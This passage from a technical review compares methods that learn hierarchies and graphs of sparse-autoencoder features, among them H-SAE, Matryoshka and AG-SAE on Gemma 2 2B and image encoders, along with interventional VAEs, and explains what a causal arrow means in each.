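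Muchane and colleagues trained the H-SAE on a billion activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, collected by running the model on Wikipedia articles in several languages. It reconstructed activations better than a TopK autoencoder, and its features included a "marriage" parent with children for divorce and engagement. But a child can activate only when its parent does, whatever the data and even if the two are unrelated, so a separate test is needed to determine whether the hierarchy is meaningful.

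### Testing hierarchies on images

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann et al., 2026) compared six types of autoencoder on activations from three image encoders. It measured whether child features are more specific than their parents, whether children of the same parent are similar, and how parents and children behave together. For example, if a "tennis racket" feature is active on 100 images and its parent "tennis" is active on 90 of those, the pair scores 0.9 for activation implication.

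The H-SAE has an explicit hierarchy. For the other SAE types, an arrow connects two features when activity in one makes activity in the other, more general one very likely. The graphs were built with 500,000 images and evaluated on another 500,000.

In ordinary TopK autoencoders, about a third of the dictionary's features already formed sensible groups. But most designs produced only two levels of hierarchy. The exception was a Matryoshka autoencoder whose nested sets differ in how many features may be active, not in dictionary size. One of its hierarchies divided birds into types and chickens further into roosters, hens and eggs, but it also placed angels under birds. Another grouped swimming pools and billiard tables under a single "pool" feature, probably because CLIP, the encoder, learned from captions.

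The H-SAE followed its activation rule, but its features were hardly more coherent than random selections of images, and its child features were often more abstract than their parents or had no clear interpretation. Enforcing a hierarchy is therefore not enough to make it meaningful. These tests used image activations, while Muchane and colleagues had worked with text, so the result doesn't show that their "marriage" hierarchy is wrong.

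Absorption was a problem for every type. Grandien and colleagues distinguish the familiar hard form, in which the parent feature is inactive when the child is active, from a soft form, in which the parent's activation falls as the child's rises. In the earlier "short" example, setting $\delta$ to 0.4 gives soft absorption, because the "starts with S" feature has a value of 1 on "sand" but only 0.6 on "short". The Matryoshka designs reduced the hard form but not the soft one.

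These tests measure meaning by the similarity of image embeddings, not by human judgement. Grandien and colleagues checked the measures of structure against the known hierarchy of ImageNet categories, but they also recommend human inspection. They note that conditional activation reflects only one of their requirements, so a better way of extracting the graph might give better hierarchies.

### Features with several parents

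A tree allows each feature only one parent. This suits "corgi", but a feature for people who appeal against court decisions is a special case of both "appeal" and "party to a lawsuit". *When Trees Are Not Enough* (Shen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) introduced the AG-SAE, which allows a feature to have any number of parents and uses the resulting graph to retrain the dictionary.

A candidate set of parents has to pass three tests. All the parents must usually be active when the child is. Their combined contribution to the activation must also resemble the child's:

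$$1-\frac{\mathbb E\,\|z_c d_c-\sum_{p} z_p d_p\|^2}{\mathbb E\,\|z_c d_c\|^2}\ \ge\ \text{a threshold},$$

where the averages cover cases in which the child $c$ is active. Suppose the child contributes $(1,1)$ and two parents contribute $(1,0)$ and $(0,0.8)$. Together the parents score $1-0.04/2=0.98$, while the first alone scores only 0.5. Finally, the child must improve the reconstruction beyond what its parents achieve, which rules out mere duplicates. The method compares whole sets of parents, since choosing each arrow separately could miss parents that fit only in combination.

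Training then repeats a cycle. The program finds the graph, trains the dictionary to fit both the activations and the graph, corrects absorption, adds features where the reconstruction still has a consistent error, and finds the graph again. To correct absorption, it splits the child's direction into parts along its parents' directions and a remainder:

$$d_c=\sum_p\delta_{cp}d_p+r_c .$$

It then moves the part of each feature's direction that belongs to its parents back to those parents. In the "short" example, the word's feature had the direction $f_2+\delta f_1$. After the correction, its direction is $f_2$, and the $f_1$ part returns to the "starts with S" feature, whose value rises from $1-\delta$ to 1.

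If absorption is complete, the parent is inactive whenever the child is active, so it would fail the first test. The correction therefore has to start from cases in which the parent is still sometimes active. Even so, a single correction to a fully trained autoencoder reduced the standard measure of absorption from 42% to 28%.

### How well the learned graph holds up

Shen and colleagues first built a toy dataset with 24 features, eight with no parents, eight with one and eight with two. The AG-SAE recovered every set of parents and rejected all 32 false candidates. An ordinary sparse autoencoder also found all 24 features, which shows that finding the right features is not enough to determine how they are related.

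On activations from Gemma 2 2B, about 65% of the AG-SAE's 30,720 features had no relations, 18% had one parent and 5% had several. The rest had children but no parents. Feature 7707, which responds to mentions of appellants, has three parents: one for appellate expressions, one for forms of the word "appeal" and one for parties to a lawsuit. All three parents were active together on 442 of the 484 tokens that activated feature 7707 and on only six other tokens, so the feature behaves almost like a logical "and" of its parents.

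Shen and colleagues tested the relations on new data by checking whether the parents still predicted the child, whether the child still added something, and whether a language model judged the labels to be related as general and specific. The AG-SAE's relations passed all three checks in 70% of cases, compared with 41% for a graph fitted afterwards to an ordinary autoencoder. *Tree SAE* (2026), a design with one parent per feature, had the lowest absorption but passed in only 19%, so low absorption does not guarantee a good graph. The first two checks favour the AG-SAE because they resemble what it was trained to achieve. The language model check is more independent, and about three quarters of the AG-SAE's relations passed it.

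Shen and colleagues also edited the language model. For each letter of the alphabet, they found the feature that best identified words starting with it, then added or ablated that feature on held-out prompts. The table gives the average effects on the model's score for that letter.

| Edit | Ordinary autoencoder | AG-SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Adding the feature | 4.22 | 4.79 |
| Ablating the feature | 3.23 | 3.91 |

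They report a 21% gain in causal yield per active feature with one feature per letter. Random directions of the same size had almost no effect. The gain fell to 5% with two features and below 3% with more, which suggests that training concentrates an existing effect in one feature more than it creates a new effect. Less absorption would explain this, since features for individual words would no longer carry part of the letter feature's effect.

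These edits show that the features affect the output, but they do not test the graph's arrows, because nobody changed a parent feature and measured the effect on its child. In any case, an arrow could not represent an effect of the parent on the child, since both are features of the same layer.

*Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) avoids this last problem by relating features in different layers. It trains the last layer's features to preserve the model's output, then works backwards, training each layer's features to predict those of the next. The relations therefore follow the direction of computation. But two features in neighbouring layers can both depend on something earlier, so one can predict the other even if intervening on the first would leave the second unchanged.

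### Learning from interventions on concepts

One can also train a generator on pictures in which someone has deliberately changed a concept. In *Intervening to learn and compose disentangled representations*, Markham, Chang and colleagues (2025) do this with variational autoencoders instead of sparse autoencoders. They add a module at the start of the decoder that turns random noise into noise terms $\epsilon$, then into concepts $c$, and finally into the vector from which the original decoder generates the picture.

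The training pictures include one ordinary group and several groups in which an intervention sets the value of a particular concept, such as thicker strokes in handwritten digits. For ordinary pictures, the module computes $c=A_0\epsilon$. For pictures with an intervention on concept $j$, it uses a separate matrix $A_j$, in which the noise terms of the other concepts no longer affect $c_j$.

For example, suppose $c_1=\epsilon_1$ and $c_2=0.5c_1+\epsilon_2$. The ordinary matrix then gives $c_2=0.5\epsilon_1+\epsilon_2$. To imitate an intervention on $c_2$ in a causal graph, the module replaces the 0.5 with zero, so $c_1$ no longer affects $c_2$. To combine two changes that never occurred together in training, one makes both replacements at once.

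As Markham and colleagues say, the module does not learn a causal graph. If $c_1$ affects $c_2$ with weight 0.5 and $c_2$ affects $c_3$ with weight 0.4, the matrix stores the total influence of $\epsilon_1$ on $c_3$, which is 0.2, but has no separate weight for each arrow. If there is an intervention on every concept and the decoder never produces the same image from two different vectors, their theorem guarantees recovery of the concepts' distribution and their linear representation, but not of the arrows.

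They tested the module on artificial pictures with eight concepts, including the colours of four background squares and the shape and size of an object in the middle. The table gives the maximum mean discrepancy, a statistical distance between generated and real pictures, where lower is better. The comparison model is a beta-VAE trained on all the groups together.

| Pictures | With the module | Beta-VAE |
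|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0099 | 0.0187 |
| One concept changed | 0.0149 | 0.0275 |
| Two concepts changed (not in training) | 0.0273 | 0.0297 |

The module did clearly better on single changes. On new combinations, the hardest test, the difference was only slightly larger than the reported variation. On handwritten digits, the beta-VAE was better at matching pictures with single changes, with a distance of 0.0183 compared with 0.0298 for the module. The module's main benefit is that users can ask for a particular combination, which the beta-VAE does not allow.

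A further experiment shows why the interventions matter. The face collection CelebA has labels but no interventions, so Markham and colleagues grouped the faces by attribute. The concepts then leaked into one another, as one would expect, because selecting pictures of people with grey hair also selects older faces, whereas changing only the hair would leave age the same.

### What an arrow means in each method

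The table compares the methods with two from earlier sections, the attribution graphs of Ameisen and colleagues and the hierarchy of Kong and colleagues. The last column covers only tests in which researchers changed the generative model and observed the result.

| Method | Meaning of an arrow from A to B | Test of the arrow by editing the model |
|---|---|---|
| Meherab and colleagues | A helps predict B across questions | None; the "ablation" uses the fitted equations |
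| Song and colleagues | A helps predict B at the same or a later token | None |
| Muchane and colleagues | B can be active only if A is | The encoder enforces the rule |
| Grandien and colleagues | B is a more specific version of A | None |
| Shen and colleagues | A is one of the features that together account for B | None; edits tested single features |
| Kong and colleagues | A and B remain associated after PC's tests | None; edits tested the effect on pictures |
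| Ameisen and colleagues | A contributes to B's input on one prompt | Ablations of A, with B recorded |

Markham and colleagues do not appear in the table because their module has no arrows between concepts.

The direction of an arrow also means different things in different methods. In a hierarchy of general and specific features, the arrow runs from "bird" to "chicken". In Kong and colleagues' selection model, it runs from "eyes" to "face", because the whole is an effect of its parts. In the attribution graphs, it follows the order of the layers. So a graph that combined arrows from several methods would have no single causal interpretation.

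Editing features could still test a hierarchy through the output, even when the parent and child are in the same layer. If the "chicken" feature encodes only what distinguishes chickens from other birds, ablating "bird" while "chicken" stays active should make a generated chicken less bird-like. If the animal still looks like a normal chicken, then probably either the "chicken" feature also encodes the bird concept or the generator doesn't use the "bird" feature.
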